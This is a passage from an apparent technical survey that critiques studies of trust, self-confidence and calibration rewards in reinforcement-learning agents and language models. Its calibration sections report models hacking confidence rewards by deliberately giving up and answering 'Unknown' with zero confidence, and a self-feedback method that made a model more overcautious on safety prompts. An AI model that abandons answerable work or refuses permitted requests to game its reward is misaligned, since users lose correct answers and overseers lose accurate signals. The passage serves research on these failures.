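*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) describes a learner that can get caught in the first loop. The learner watches a more experienced agent, the mentor, and sees which states it passes through but not which actions it takes. It builds one model of what its own actions do and another of how the mentor moves. To value a state, it estimates the value of taking its own best action and the value of making the mentor's move, then uses the higher estimate. This is valid as long as the learner can do everything the mentor does, even if it does not yet know which of its actions would copy the mentor's move.

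Problems arise in states the mentor rarely visits. For example, a learner might be in a state from which it can reach a place worth 10 or a place worth 0. It has never seen the mentor there, so its model of the mentor contains only a starting assumption, equivalent to having seen each outcome once. The learner has tried its own best action 18 times and reached the good place 5 times. With the same starting assumption added, its counts are 6 good outcomes and 14 bad ones.

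| | Mentor's move | Learner's best action |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad outcomes counted | 1 and 1 | 6 and 14 |
| Estimated value | 5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 2.89 | 1.00 |
| Value minus two standard deviations | −0.77 | 1.00 |

A learner that takes the higher estimate values the state at 5 and keeps returning to it. More attempts don't help, because they update only the model of the learner's own actions. Only the mentor could correct the other model, and the learner can't control where the mentor goes.

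Price and Boutilier's remedy is a confidence test. The learner subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each model's estimate and uses the model with the higher result, which here is the model of its own actions. The subtraction only affects the choice of model, so the state's value is the full estimate of 3, not the reduced figure of 1. A pessimistic critic would instead lower the value itself. In their experiment, a learner without the test kept relying on a misleading model of its mentor, while a learner with the test stopped doing so.

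A strict test can also reject good advice. Suppose the learner had seen the mentor make two visits and reach the good place both times. The mentor's move would then have an estimated value of 7.5, but a test that subtracts five standard deviations would still favour the learner's own action, scoring it −2.00 against −2.18 for the mentor's. This kind of distrust does fairly little harm, because the learner falls back on ordinary reinforcement learning, which continues to collect evidence, and loses only the head start the mentor could have given it.

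### When low trust slows learning

In Zhang and colleagues' work on self-doubt and recovery, the meta-trust variable changes how fast the agent learns from everything. Its input is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the critic's value for a state and the sum of the reward that follows and the discounted value of the next state. Trust rises by a small step when the variance of recent errors is below its running average and falls by a larger step otherwise. Because trust helps set the learning rate, an unstable agent changes its policy more slowly.

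Trust is hard to keep when it falls in larger steps than it rises. If it falls by 0.05 after a bad reading and rises by 0.01 after a good one, one bad reading cancels five good ones, so trust holds only if at least five readings in six are good. Zhang and colleagues use steps of 0.05 down and 0.02 up, which require at least five in seven, or 71%.

Ordinary noise would not produce that many. If the variance fluctuates evenly around a steady level, about half the readings are below average. With the study's steps, trust then falls by 0.015 per reading and drops from 1 to 0 in about 67 readings, or about 50 with steps of 0.05 and 0.01. Variance readings are somewhat lopsided, which raises the share below average, but only to 68% at most for independent, normally distributed errors and a slow-moving average. The share gets closer to 50% as each reading covers more errors. Occasional very large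 errors could raise it, because they pull the average up.

The rule therefore rewards falling variance rather than low variance. If the variance is constant, the running average, which starts at zero in the published algorithm, approaches it from below and never exceeds it. Every reading then counts as bad, so even an agent with no instability loses its trust.

Zhang and colleagues include no obvious guard against this. They specify no dead band (a range of small changes that the rule ignores), and they allow trust to fall to zero. A "fail-safe" stops low trust from raising the learning rate above its base level, but it doesn't stop the rate from shrinking. The paper does not give the function that turns trust into a learning rate, so it is unclear whether learning stops altogether at zero trust.

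If learning does nearly halt, the distrust loop sustains itself. The critic stops improving, so the variance of its errors stops falling, so there are too few good readings for trust to recover.

The experiments used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Zhang and colleagues added a random number between −10 and 10 to half of the rewards and trained each version of the agent five times. They counted a run as a failure if its return was still below zero at the end.

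| Version | Mean final return | Worst run | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without meta-trust | −6 | −16 | 4 of 5 |
| PPO with an adaptive learning rate | 30 | −7 | 2 of 5 |
| Trust that can fall but never rise | −44 | −242 | 3 of 5 |
| Trust with equal steps of 0.03 | 30 | −10 | 2 of 5 |
| Full meta-trust | 62 | −26 | 1 of 5 |

The version whose trust could never recover had the lowest mean and by far the worst single run, which fits the idea that permanent distrust is harmful. The evidence for the full method is weak, because it had only one fewer failed run out of five than the adaptive learning rate, and its own worst run was worse than that of three alternatives. In a second comparison under steady noise, adding meta-trust lowered the mean return from 127 to 89. When the share of corrupted rewards rose from 20% to 60% during training, meta-trust raised the mean only from 19 to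 21 but reduced failures from two to one.

Equal steps alone can't explain why trust collapsed and stayed low in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, though they conclude from this result that unequal steps are necessary. Given the same sequence of readings, their rule always leaves trust at least as high with steps of 0.03 up and 0.03 down as with steps of 0.02 up and 0.05 down. The two agents learned differently and so had different readings, which may explain the collapse.

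### Trust in separate experiences

A largely overlapping team, Zhang and colleagues, designed the Monitor–Trust–Regulator framework for an agent that cannot tell which rewards are corrupt. False rewards change such an agent's policy, which determines what it experiences next, so an early error can grow. The framework can give each experience its own weight instead of slowing all learning at once.

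The monitor tracks how much the policy changes between updates, whether it keeps preferring the same action, and how much its entropy fluctuates. Every 1,000 steps, the trust estimator fits two groups to these measurements and treats one as stable. An experience's weight is the estimated probability that it belongs to the stable group. This procedure will usually find two groups even when every reward is sound, so some good experience may get a low weight. But a low weight only reduces an experience's influence, and a later estimate can raise the weight, so the agent is less likely to lose good experience permanently.

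Zhang and colleagues followed the average trust weight in HalfCheetah under three kinds of bad feedback:

- **Random replacement.** In the middle part of training, a random number between −1 and 1 replaced 30% of the rewards. Trust fell, settled at a lower level and recovered when the corruption ended.
- **Added noise.** Every reward included random noise that averaged zero. Trust built up gradually and settled at a moderate to high level.
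- **Reversal.** For the first 30% of training, the agent received the negative of the true reward. Trust was low during that period and recovered afterwards.

They interpret the contrast between the first two cases as a sign that the mechanism distinguishes misleading feedback from merely noisy feedback. But random replacement isn't misleading on average, because the replacements average zero. The expected reward is therefore 70% of the true reward everywhere, and the best policy stays the same. The mechanism may instead have responded to how badly the corruption disrupted learning.

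Reversed rewards are misleading but consistent, so an agent could learn coherently to run the wrong way, and the monitor measures only coherence. The low trust in that test may instead reflect the start of training, when any policy changes quickly. Trust was also slow to build up in the test with harmless noise. A curve for an agent with correct rewards from the start would help to separate the effect of reversed rewards from that of early training. Average trust also can't show whether corrupted experiences receive less weight than uncorrupted ones, which would require comparing the weights of both from the same period.

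The effect on returns was uneven. With 30% of rewards replaced at random, the mechanism raised PPO's mean return over five runs from 805 to 854, well within the variation between runs, and the worst-case return from 383 to 634. When the corruption occurred only in certain states, the mean rose from 1,054 to 1,914. This second result is more convincing because corruption limited to some states can change which policy looks best, and separate weights have a clear advantage over a lower learning rate only in that case.

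The mechanism worked best when the weights affected only the policy's learning. Applying them to the critic as well made training unstable, possibly because a critic that ignores distrusted experience has less chance to correct the errors that caused the distrust.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether early errors do lasting damage to a simple image classifier. For the first 30% of training, they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6, then restored the correct labels. The classifier recovered to about 98% accuracy, but the entropy of its predictions had dropped early and stayed low. They call this "epistemic lock-in" and report that entropy separated the mislabelled phase from the later one with an AUROC of 0.81.

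However, low entropy is expected from a classifier that is right 98% of the time. Entropy also tends to fall as any classifier trains, so it would separate early steps from late ones even if all the labels were correct. The experiment did not test whether trust weights prevent lock-in, because the regulator was switched off.

### Learned helplessness

In psychology, learned helplessness means that an animal stops trying to escape something unpleasant after learning that its actions make no difference. *The Agency Circuit* (Shahid, 2026) applies the idea to agents that give up in a punishing part of their environment. Repeated penalties lower the estimated value of every action there, including those that lead out. The agent settles into a repetitive pattern, and further penalties seem to confirm its low estimates.

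Curiosity does not necessarily break this loop. Many curious agents get an extra reward when something surprises them, but a trap that punishes the agent the same way every time soon stops being surprising.

Shahid tested a remedy in a 20-by-20 grid with a 5-by-5 trap in the middle. A small network, trained to predict how much punishment the next 20 steps will bring, reads the last 50 steps and outputs a helplessness score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds 0.8 inside the trap, and the mechanism has not intervened in the last 10 steps, the agent takes a step in one of the four directions at random. Each intervention also raises a "control" value towards 1. This value lowers the helplessness score and then fades by 0.5% per step.

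In ten runs, a standard deep Q-network (DQN) and a curiosity-driven version of it almost never reached the goal. The agent with the helplessness score reached the goal in most episodes and left the trap quickly.

It is unclear how much of this success came from the interventions. Once the control value is near 1, even the maximum helplessness score can't trigger another intervention until the control value falls below 0.2, which takes about 320 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so it allows about two interventions. By the end of training, the standard DQN was taking 10% of its steps at random, or about 50 per episode, and it remained trapped. One or two extra random steps could matter if the final tests switched ordinary exploration off, but Shahid does not report whether they did. The right comparison would be an agent that takes the same number of random steps in the trap at arbitrary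 moments, much like random asking in the tests of when to call an expert.

The mechanism also needs a designer to mark the trap in advance, which gives the agent information that the other two agents did not have. Someone would have to mark the trap again in a new layout.

Shahid tested the trained agents on two new kinds of trap in the same place. In one, actions failed 90% of the time, and in the other, any action sent the agent back to the start. The agent with the helplessness score did well in both, which Shahid takes as evidence of a general recovery skill. But in the second trap, every action has the same result, so a random step can't help the agent escape. Its success there must have come mainly from a policy that goes around the trap, which it had presumably learned during training.

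### Rewarding a model for its own confidence

Confidence can also serve as the reward itself, and then no outside result has to confirm that an answer was right. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, trained language models this way on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes ten solutions to each question, each starting with a different word or word fragment (a token).
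2. For every token of the final answer, the method takes the model's probability for its first choice minus that for its second. The average of these gaps is the confidence. If the gaps in a two-token answer are 0.85 and 0.30, the confidence is 0.575.
3. The method ranks the solutions by confidence and trains a separate reward model to predict the ranking from the text.
4. PPO trains the language model to write solutions that the reward model scores highly.

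A shorter version skips the last two steps and uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO raises the probability of the higher-ranked solution relative to a lower-ranked one, and it doesn't need a reward model. The table gives the results as rounded percentages.

| Model and test | Accuracy: before, PPO, DPO | ECE: before, PPO, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54, 61, 60 | 25, 20, 31 |
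| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97, 97, 97 | 16, 5, 19 |
| Qwen 2.5, MultiArith | 79, 78, 72 | 21, 18, 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, GSM8K | 54, 59, 51 | 43, 42, 38 |
| Gemma 2, MultiArith | 98, 99, 96 | 7, 8, 11 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 86, 88, 85 | 12, 13, 17 |

PPO raised accuracy in five of the six tests, though only slightly in some, and improved calibration in four. DPO lowered accuracy in four tests and made calibration worse in five. The claim by van Niekerk and colleagues that their method improves calibration on all tasks is therefore too strong, even for PPO.

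The first row shows how a model can become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but if Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 80% before training, 81% after PPO and 91% after DPO, so DPO raised confidence by roughly twice as much as accuracy.

PPO may have done better because its reward model scores only the text. Van Niekerk and colleagues argue that confident answers tend to come with more reasoning, so the reward model could learn to favour good reasoning. They also argue that the model being trained can't raise the score of a given text just by becoming more confident in it. In one example, Phi-2 gave the same wrong answer before and after PPO, but its probability for that answer fell from 0.993 to 0.712.

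The experiment also ran the loop only once, because all the confidence scores came from the model before training. If a designer kept recomputing them, the model could become more confident in the answer it already favoured, whether or not that answer was right. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and each round of training multiplies each answer's probability by the model's current confidence in it, then rescales the two to add up to 100%. After three rounds, the first answer has a probability of 96%. As the second answer becomes rare, the model has fewer chances to learn from it.

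If the first answer is right on 70% of such questions, the model's accuracy on them rises from 54% to about 68%. Training looks successful, even though the model is now 96% confident in answers that are right 70% of the time. Van Niekerk and colleagues did not run repeated rounds, so their results don't show whether real models would collapse onto a few confident answers in this way.

Van Niekerk and colleagues found that the method can strengthen a tendency the model already has. When they trained Gemma 2 on XSTest, a set of prompts for testing whether models are too cautious about safety, it became even more cautious. A language model acting as judge preferred the new responses 63% of the time. They list the result both as an improvement in safety and as a possible harm. The reward could not distinguish the improvement from the harm because it measured only how sure the model was. A reward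 for accurate confidence could, but it needs correct answers to check against.

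## Language-model agents that predict their own success

A language model can output its trust weight as a percentage next to an answer or action. If the designer knows during training which answers are right, the reward can depend on how well the percentage matches the outcome, not just on how high it is.

### Why a reward for correct answers is not enough

Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and has a 60% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.6 whether it states a confidence of 10%, 60% or 100%, so this reward does not encourage it to state the true figure. Language models also tend to be overconfident from the start. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards and found that models trained for correctness alone were generally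 the most overconfident.

RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Mehul Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence, which is the Brier score for a single answer:

reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average reward is

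p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last expression has one term for each of the designer's goals. The subtracted term is zero only if the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The other term, p², grows as the model gets better at answering. The table applies the formula to the model with a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
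|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RLCR also rewards a model for distinguishing questions it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If it can't tell the halves apart, it does best by stating a confidence of 0.6 every time, which gets an average reward of 0.36. Stating 0.9 on the first half and 0.3 on the second would raise the average to 0.45.

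### Rewards that make giving up worthwhile

If a designer drops the correctness term and rewards only accurate confidence, the model can get the highest reward by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with probability p of being right earns at most −p × (1 − p) on average. That is −0.24 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given with a confidence of 0.

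Keeping the correctness term but doubling the penalty causes a milder version of the same problem. If p is the chance of being right, the best average reward becomes p × (2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%. A model with a 40% chance gets an average of −0.08 by trying its best and stating 0.4, and 0 by giving up.

Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. The expected reward must be highest when the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, and that maximum must never fall as *p* rises. RLCR's reward meets both conditions, and its maximum is *p*², which increases with *p*.

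The researchers tested several rewards on Qwen 2.5, a language model with 3 billion parameters. In one test, each question came with source texts, but they removed two of the texts at random, so the model sometimes lacked the information it needed. The table shows the model's accuracy after training.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
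| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The double penalty reduced the model's right answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models that gave up wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. This response is perfectly calibrated, but the drop in accuracy shows that the model could have answered many of the abandoned questions. In terms of the four cases, giving up on those questions is an error of distrust.

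The incentive to give up did not always have a visible effect. The double penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but hardly changed it on BigMath, another mathematics set. This was true even for hard BigMath questions, which the model got right only about 32% of the time. That figure may average questions the model nearly always gets right with questions it nearly always gets wrong, and giving up on the ones it gets wrong would barely lower accuracy. Tan and colleagues leave the exact conditions for this effect to future work.

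A designer can also choose whether to penalise overconfidence or underconfidence more. RLCR's average reward falls by 0.04 whether the stated confidence is 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. Another reward in the study gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, where *c* is the stated confidence. If the agent has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.234 for a stated confidence of 0.6, 0.156 for 0.8 and 0.196 for 0.4, so overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the average reward about twice as much as understating it by the same amount.

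As expected, rewards that were more lenient towards overconfidence generally produced more overconfident models, on four datasets and with three small models. The exception was Qwen 3 (4 billion parameters) on DeepMath-103K, where badly formatted answers distorted the results. Each model was tested on questions from the same dataset it was trained on, so the experiments don't show whether the bias trained into a model would persist on unfamiliar material.

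### How search and code affect confidence

An agent that can use tools has to assess its own knowledge and also judge whether a web page answers the question or a program did what it was supposed to do. Xuan and colleagues compared these two kinds of tool using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The model answered from memory, then with a tool it knew about only from its instructions, and finally with a tool it had learned to use through reinforcement learning. The table gives its mean confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

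| Tool and test | No tool | Instructions only | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions (NQ) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Using search made models more confident in their wrong answers, while running code made them less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns some text, and the model may treat any text that resembles the question as support for its answer.

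This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the tool. The search questions were about facts and the code questions about mathematics, and the model started out so confident in its wrong mathematical answers that its confidence could hardly rise. Code also made the model worse at mathematics at first. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63% to 49% when it had only instructions, so some of the lost confidence may reflect real difficulty with the tool. A cleaner test would keep the questions fixed and vary only the feedback, for example with a search tool that reports when it has found nothing relevant.

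Code did not cure overtrust either. Even the agents trained to use it were still almost 90% confident, on average, in these wrong answers.

### What carried over to unfamiliar questions

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with rewards for both accuracy and calibration. In training, the agents answered questions from NQ and HotpotQA by searching a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The researchers tested transfer on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions not used in training, with the same search engine.

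Besides RLCR's reward, the researchers tried reducing its calibration penalty to a third, and they designed a reward of their own, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward (MSCR):

reward if right = 1 + β₁ × [1 − (1 − c)²]

reward if wrong = −β₂ × c²

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the strength of the calibration terms. Under RLCR, right and wrong answers receive the same reward when both have a confidence of 0. Under MSCR, a right answer always receives at least 1 more than a wrong one.

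MSCR is less novel than it looks. If its constants β₁ and β₂ are both 0.5, every reward is 1.5 times the reward under RLCR with a one-third penalty, so the best behaviour is the same. If the constants differ, the model no longer earns the most reward by stating its confidence honestly. For example, if β₁ is twice β₂, a model with a 60% chance of being right earns the most by stating 75%.

The table gives results on the unfamiliar questions after training for correctness only, with RLCR and with MSCR.

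| Model | Accuracy: correctness only, RLCR, MSCR | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 34.8%, 21.2%, 36.6% | 0.61, 0.03, 0.19 | 0.70, 0.98, 0.76 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 40.7%, 24.4%, 40.9% | 0.44, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.78, 0.94, 0.84 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 42.2%, 33.1%, 41.8% | 0.29, 0.04, 0.11 | 0.87, 0.97, 0.93 |

RLCR is almost perfect by ECE and AUROC, but it lowered the models' accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, which Xuan and colleagues interpret as reward hacking. A model can improve both measures by giving up on a question and stating a confidence near 0, because that confidence is well calibrated for a wrong answer and makes it easy to rank below the right ones.

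On NQ, which was part of its training, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 65.2% accuracy with RLCR and 61.1% with the correctness-only reward. On the unfamiliar questions, it did far worse with RLCR than with the correctness-only reward, which a test on NQ alone would have missed.

These losses differ from the results of Tan and colleagues, in which accuracy mostly held up, but they do not contradict the derivation of RLCR's reward. The derivation proves only that giving up is not the best policy, and giving up may still be easier to learn than stating honest confidence. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right but habitually states a confidence of 0.9. Its average reward under RLCR is −0.45, so it does much better by giving up, which earns 0. Stating an honest 0.2 would earn only slightly more, 0.04. With the penalty reduced to a third, the overconfident attempt earns −0.02, so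 the model gains very little by giving up. This would explain why the reduced penalty and MSCR both preserved accuracy much better, although Xuan and colleagues did not test it directly.

MSCR's gains on unfamiliar questions are more convincing, because accuracy stayed about the same while AUROC improved for all three models. Scaling down every confidence score could have reduced ECE but not raised AUROC.

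However, the unfamiliar questions may have been easier to judge than the familiar ones. For all three models, ECE after MSCR training was lower on SimpleQA-verified than on either training dataset. Before calibration training, the models already separated right from wrong answers better on SimpleQA-verified. The test therefore shows that the skill carried over to new factual questions, but not that it would carry over to questions that make self-assessment harder.

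Xuan and colleagues also replaced the fixed copy of Wikipedia with live web search, which returns noisier results, and asked the same unfamiliar questions. They report better calibration than ordinary training gives, with similar accuracy. This is evidence that the calibration transfers to a different version of the same tool.

They did not test transfer from search to code. The agent they tested on mathematics had its own calibration training with a code tool, so its results show only that the reward can work in both settings. Its ECE on AIME 2024 fell from 0.69 to 0.57, which is still very poor, and its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.55, barely above chance.

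### Giving extra weight to wrong forecasts

All the rewards above directly reward the model for the confidence it states. Prospective Hindsight, a method from Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce (not the researchers behind the self-doubt method), instead uses the model's forecast to decide which attempts should count most in training:

1. The model answers a question or takes a turn in a conversation.
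2. Before any feedback arrives, a second prompt asks the same model whether its response will succeed. The model replies yes, no or unsure.
3. A checker scores the response.
4. If the forecast was wrong, training multiplies the weight of that attempt by 1 + α, where α is normally 1. If the forecast was right or the model was unsure, the weight stays at 1.

When α is 1, an unexpected success or failure counts twice as much for or against the response. The update doesn't directly reward accurate forecasts, but training on the responses can also change the forecasts because the same network produces both.

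Zhang and colleagues argue that wrong forecasts identify the cases where the model lacked information that only the outcome revealed. But a forecast can also be wrong by chance. A model with a 60% chance of success should forecast success, and it will still be wrong 40% of the time. The method gives those attempts extra weight even though the model made the best forecast available.

In the first experiments, each task required a single response that a program could check. Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, answered multiple-choice chemistry questions or chose a software tool and filled in its inputs. The training method, SDPO, has the model learn from a copy of itself that has seen a correct solution. The researchers capped every weight at double in these experiments, so raising α from 1 to 2 did not change them. The table gives the share of predicted successes that failed, averaged over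 the last five training steps.

| Which attempts got extra weight | Chemistry questions | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| None (SDPO alone) | 34.2% | 40.7% |
| A random selection, double weight | 33.3% | 36.3% |
| All failures, double weight | 25.0% | 39.3% |
| Wrong forecasts, 1.5 times the weight | 20.9% | 36.2% |
| Wrong forecasts, double weight (α at 1) | 23.9% | 33.6% |
| Wrong forecasts, double weight (α at 2, capped) | 24.9% | 38.2% |

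On the chemistry questions, the best weighting cut the share of overconfident failures from 34.2% to 20.9%, and average accuracy during training was slightly higher. Giving extra weight to randomly selected attempts had little effect there, so it matters which attempts are chosen. But giving extra weight to all failures, which requires no forecast, produced about two thirds of the improvement.

A very weak version of the method did nearly as well. With α at 0.1, a wrong forecast counts only 1.1 times as much as a right one, which hardly changes training, yet the share of overconfident failures fell to 25.3%. Either tiny changes in weight have a large effect, or some of the gap between SDPO and the other versions comes from variation between runs. The tool-use results are also a reason for caution, because random selection did as well as one of the three versions based on forecasts and better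 than another, and the two versions that both used double weight differed by 4.6 percentage points.

A model's predicted successes also fail less often when it gets better at its task. Early in training with the 1.5 weighting, Olmo got about 77% of the chemistry questions wrong, and about 77% of its predicted successes failed, so its forecasts contained almost no information. By the end, it got 26.8% of all the questions wrong and 20.9% of those it had predicted it would get right. The forecasts had become useful, but most of the drop from 77% to 20.9% came from better answers.

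By this measure, it is unclear which weighting taught the model most about itself. With α at 1, the model got 32.5% of all answers wrong at the end and 23.9% of those it predicted it would get right, a wider gap than with the 1.5 weighting. With α at 2, which gave the same weights in practice, the gap was narrower (28.3% and 24.9%).

### Overtrust in single answers, distrust in conversations

Zhang and colleagues also trained Olmo in long conversations about school mathematics. GPT-4.1 played either a lazy student who wanted help with homework or a teacher who wanted grading comments, and both disliked text that looked machine-written. The researchers combined Prospective Hindsight with three training methods: reinforcement learning from a score for each turn, self-distillation, and both together. Wrong forecasts were mainly overtrust in the single-response tasks and distrust in the conversations:

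| Setting | Predicted success, but failed | Predicted failure, but succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single responses | 34.1% | 2.7% |
| Conversations, reinforcement learning | 4–5% | 13.8% |
| Conversations, self-distillation | 4–5% | 27.9% |
| Conversations, both methods | 4–5% | 34.5% |

These are shares of all attempts or turns. The researchers conclude that the typical error depends on the type of task, but they also measured success differently across task types. In the conversations, a language model with the same weights as the agent judged each turn after seeing the user's next message. The figures therefore measure how often the same model gave different answers to two prompts, one of which contained more information. If the model misunderstands what users want, the forecast and the judgement can agree and both be wrong.

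The prompts may have produced some of the distrust. The forecasting prompt lists forbidden formatting and tells the model to be strict and to predict failure if it finds even one piece of bold text or a numbered list. The judge instead looks for signs that the user was satisfied. If a response contains one bold word and the user doesn't object, the forecast is failure and the judgement is success, which counts as distrust. But the forecasting prompt can't explain the whole pattern, because the rate of distrust varied with the training method, from 13.8% to 34.5%.

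In the reinforcement-learning setting, forecasts at the strongest weighting (α = 2) drifted towards always predicting failure. Only 2.5% of the remaining predicted successes failed, compared with 5.3% without the method, so this weighting scored best on overtrust. The forecasts were right 84% of the time, but mainly because most turns fail and the forecasts nearly always predicted failure. With α at 1, 3.1% of predicted successes failed, but the forecasts were right 87.8% of the time.

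A gate that used these drifting forecasts would hand over almost every turn. It would seldom overtrust the agent, but would leave it little chance to act on its own. Prospective Hindsight has no such gate and uses the forecasts only during training.

Zhang and colleagues found similar patterns when they tested a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, on single responses, and when GPT-5.4 simulated the user in the conversations. They did not test whether a model that had learned to forecast its success at one task, such as chemistry, could also forecast its success at tasks it had not trained on, such as tool use.

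### Recognising hopeless tasks

In a long task, an agent may need to predict early whether it will succeed, so that it can ask for help before wasting effort or doing damage. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state their probability of success at every step. The main tests ran the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores.

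The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt each task several times (six in this study) and compares each attempt with the group's average. The final result of an attempt is the correct label for all its steps. If the agent states a 0.7 probability of success at some step and later fails, the calibration reward is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. If it later succeeds, the reward is 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. A separate term rewards success, so training also encourages the agent to complete the task.

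Such forecasts are hard to evaluate because an attempt's length can reveal its outcome. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones run to a limit of 50. Every step after the tenth then belongs to a failure, so an agent whose confidence fell with each step, whatever its progress, would get a high AUROC. In preliminary experiments on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79 in ALFWorld, compared with 0.68 for the trained agent's confidence. A step counter is therefore an important baseline here, as it is for LucidWM's imagined futures.

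Hathidara separated these effects by looking at the first few steps and comparing different sets of attempts. The table gives the AUROC before training and its range across four versions of the calibration reward.

| What the AUROC compares | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts, first step only | 0.562 | 0.642–0.700 |
| All attempts, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Different tasks, first three steps | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
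| Attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |

The agent got better at recognising from the start which tasks it would fail, but it did not detectably improve at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Such a forecast could help in deciding which tasks to give to a human, but not in deciding when to abandon a failing attempt and start again.

However, the evidence against a difference within tasks is weak. That comparison needs tasks with at least one success and one failure both before and after training, and only 7 to 13 tasks qualified for each version of the reward, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Each version also had only one training run.

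Calibration error fell much more, from an ECE of 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, while the untrained agent's mean confidence was 47.5%. Always stating 5.7% would have brought ECE close to zero. Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

A more practical measure is how often the agent succeeds when it is most confident. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to 56–66%. The overall success rate was 20%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before, so it had not learned to predict failure and then cause it. Within that top 10%, however, higher confidence did not reliably mean more success, so Hathidara advises against relying only on the highest values.

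The preliminary experiments also compared six kinds of calibration reward in WebShop, a simulated online shop. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, with no significant differences, compared with 0.56 without one. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that the form of the reward matters, because the WebShop agent learned from recorded attempts with fixed results and so could not improve its calibration by failing on purpose.

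Those experiments give another reason for caution about the policy's own probabilities, which many gates use as a sign of confidence. Before training, the sharpness of the model's word probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, sharpness had an AUROC of 0.43 in WebShop and 0.40 in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, while stated confidence scored 0.85 and 0.72. The probabilities had become much sharper overall, and slightly more so on steps that led to failure. A gate based on them would have done worse than chance, although the same training had made stated confidence useful.

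Hathidara also trained a live agent in TextWorld. This agent did get better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task during the first three steps, with AUROC rising by 0.07, but the improvement disappeared over the full length of the attempts. The agent was trained afresh in TextWorld, so what the paper describes as transfer to a second environment is transfer of the training method. The main experiments do not test whether an agent that learned to predict its failures in one environment can do so in another. Results from live training in WebShop were inconclusive because the agent succeeded too rarely.

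## Why trust learned in some layouts fails in others

Hathidara's agents learned to forecast success from their own attempts at a limited set of tasks, and other trained trust mechanisms similarly learn from a limited set of levels. What they learn can fail in new levels for at least four reasons. The training levels may produce too few failures, the mechanism may miss whatever the policy misses, it may depend on how a level looks rather than how its walls and objects are arranged, or the agent may succeed less often in the new levels. These causes can occur together but need different remedies, so each is worth testing for.

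### Too few failures to learn from

A trust function learns to recognise failure from examples, but a well-trained agent rarely fails in its training levels. If the agent succeeds in 98% of 1,000 training episodes, the function has only 20 failures to learn from, and many of them may be the same accident at the same difficult jump. The function can then score well by giving nearly every action a high weight. Those failures may also be unusual, because the agent has already learned to avoid other mistakes in the training levels that it may still make elsewhere.

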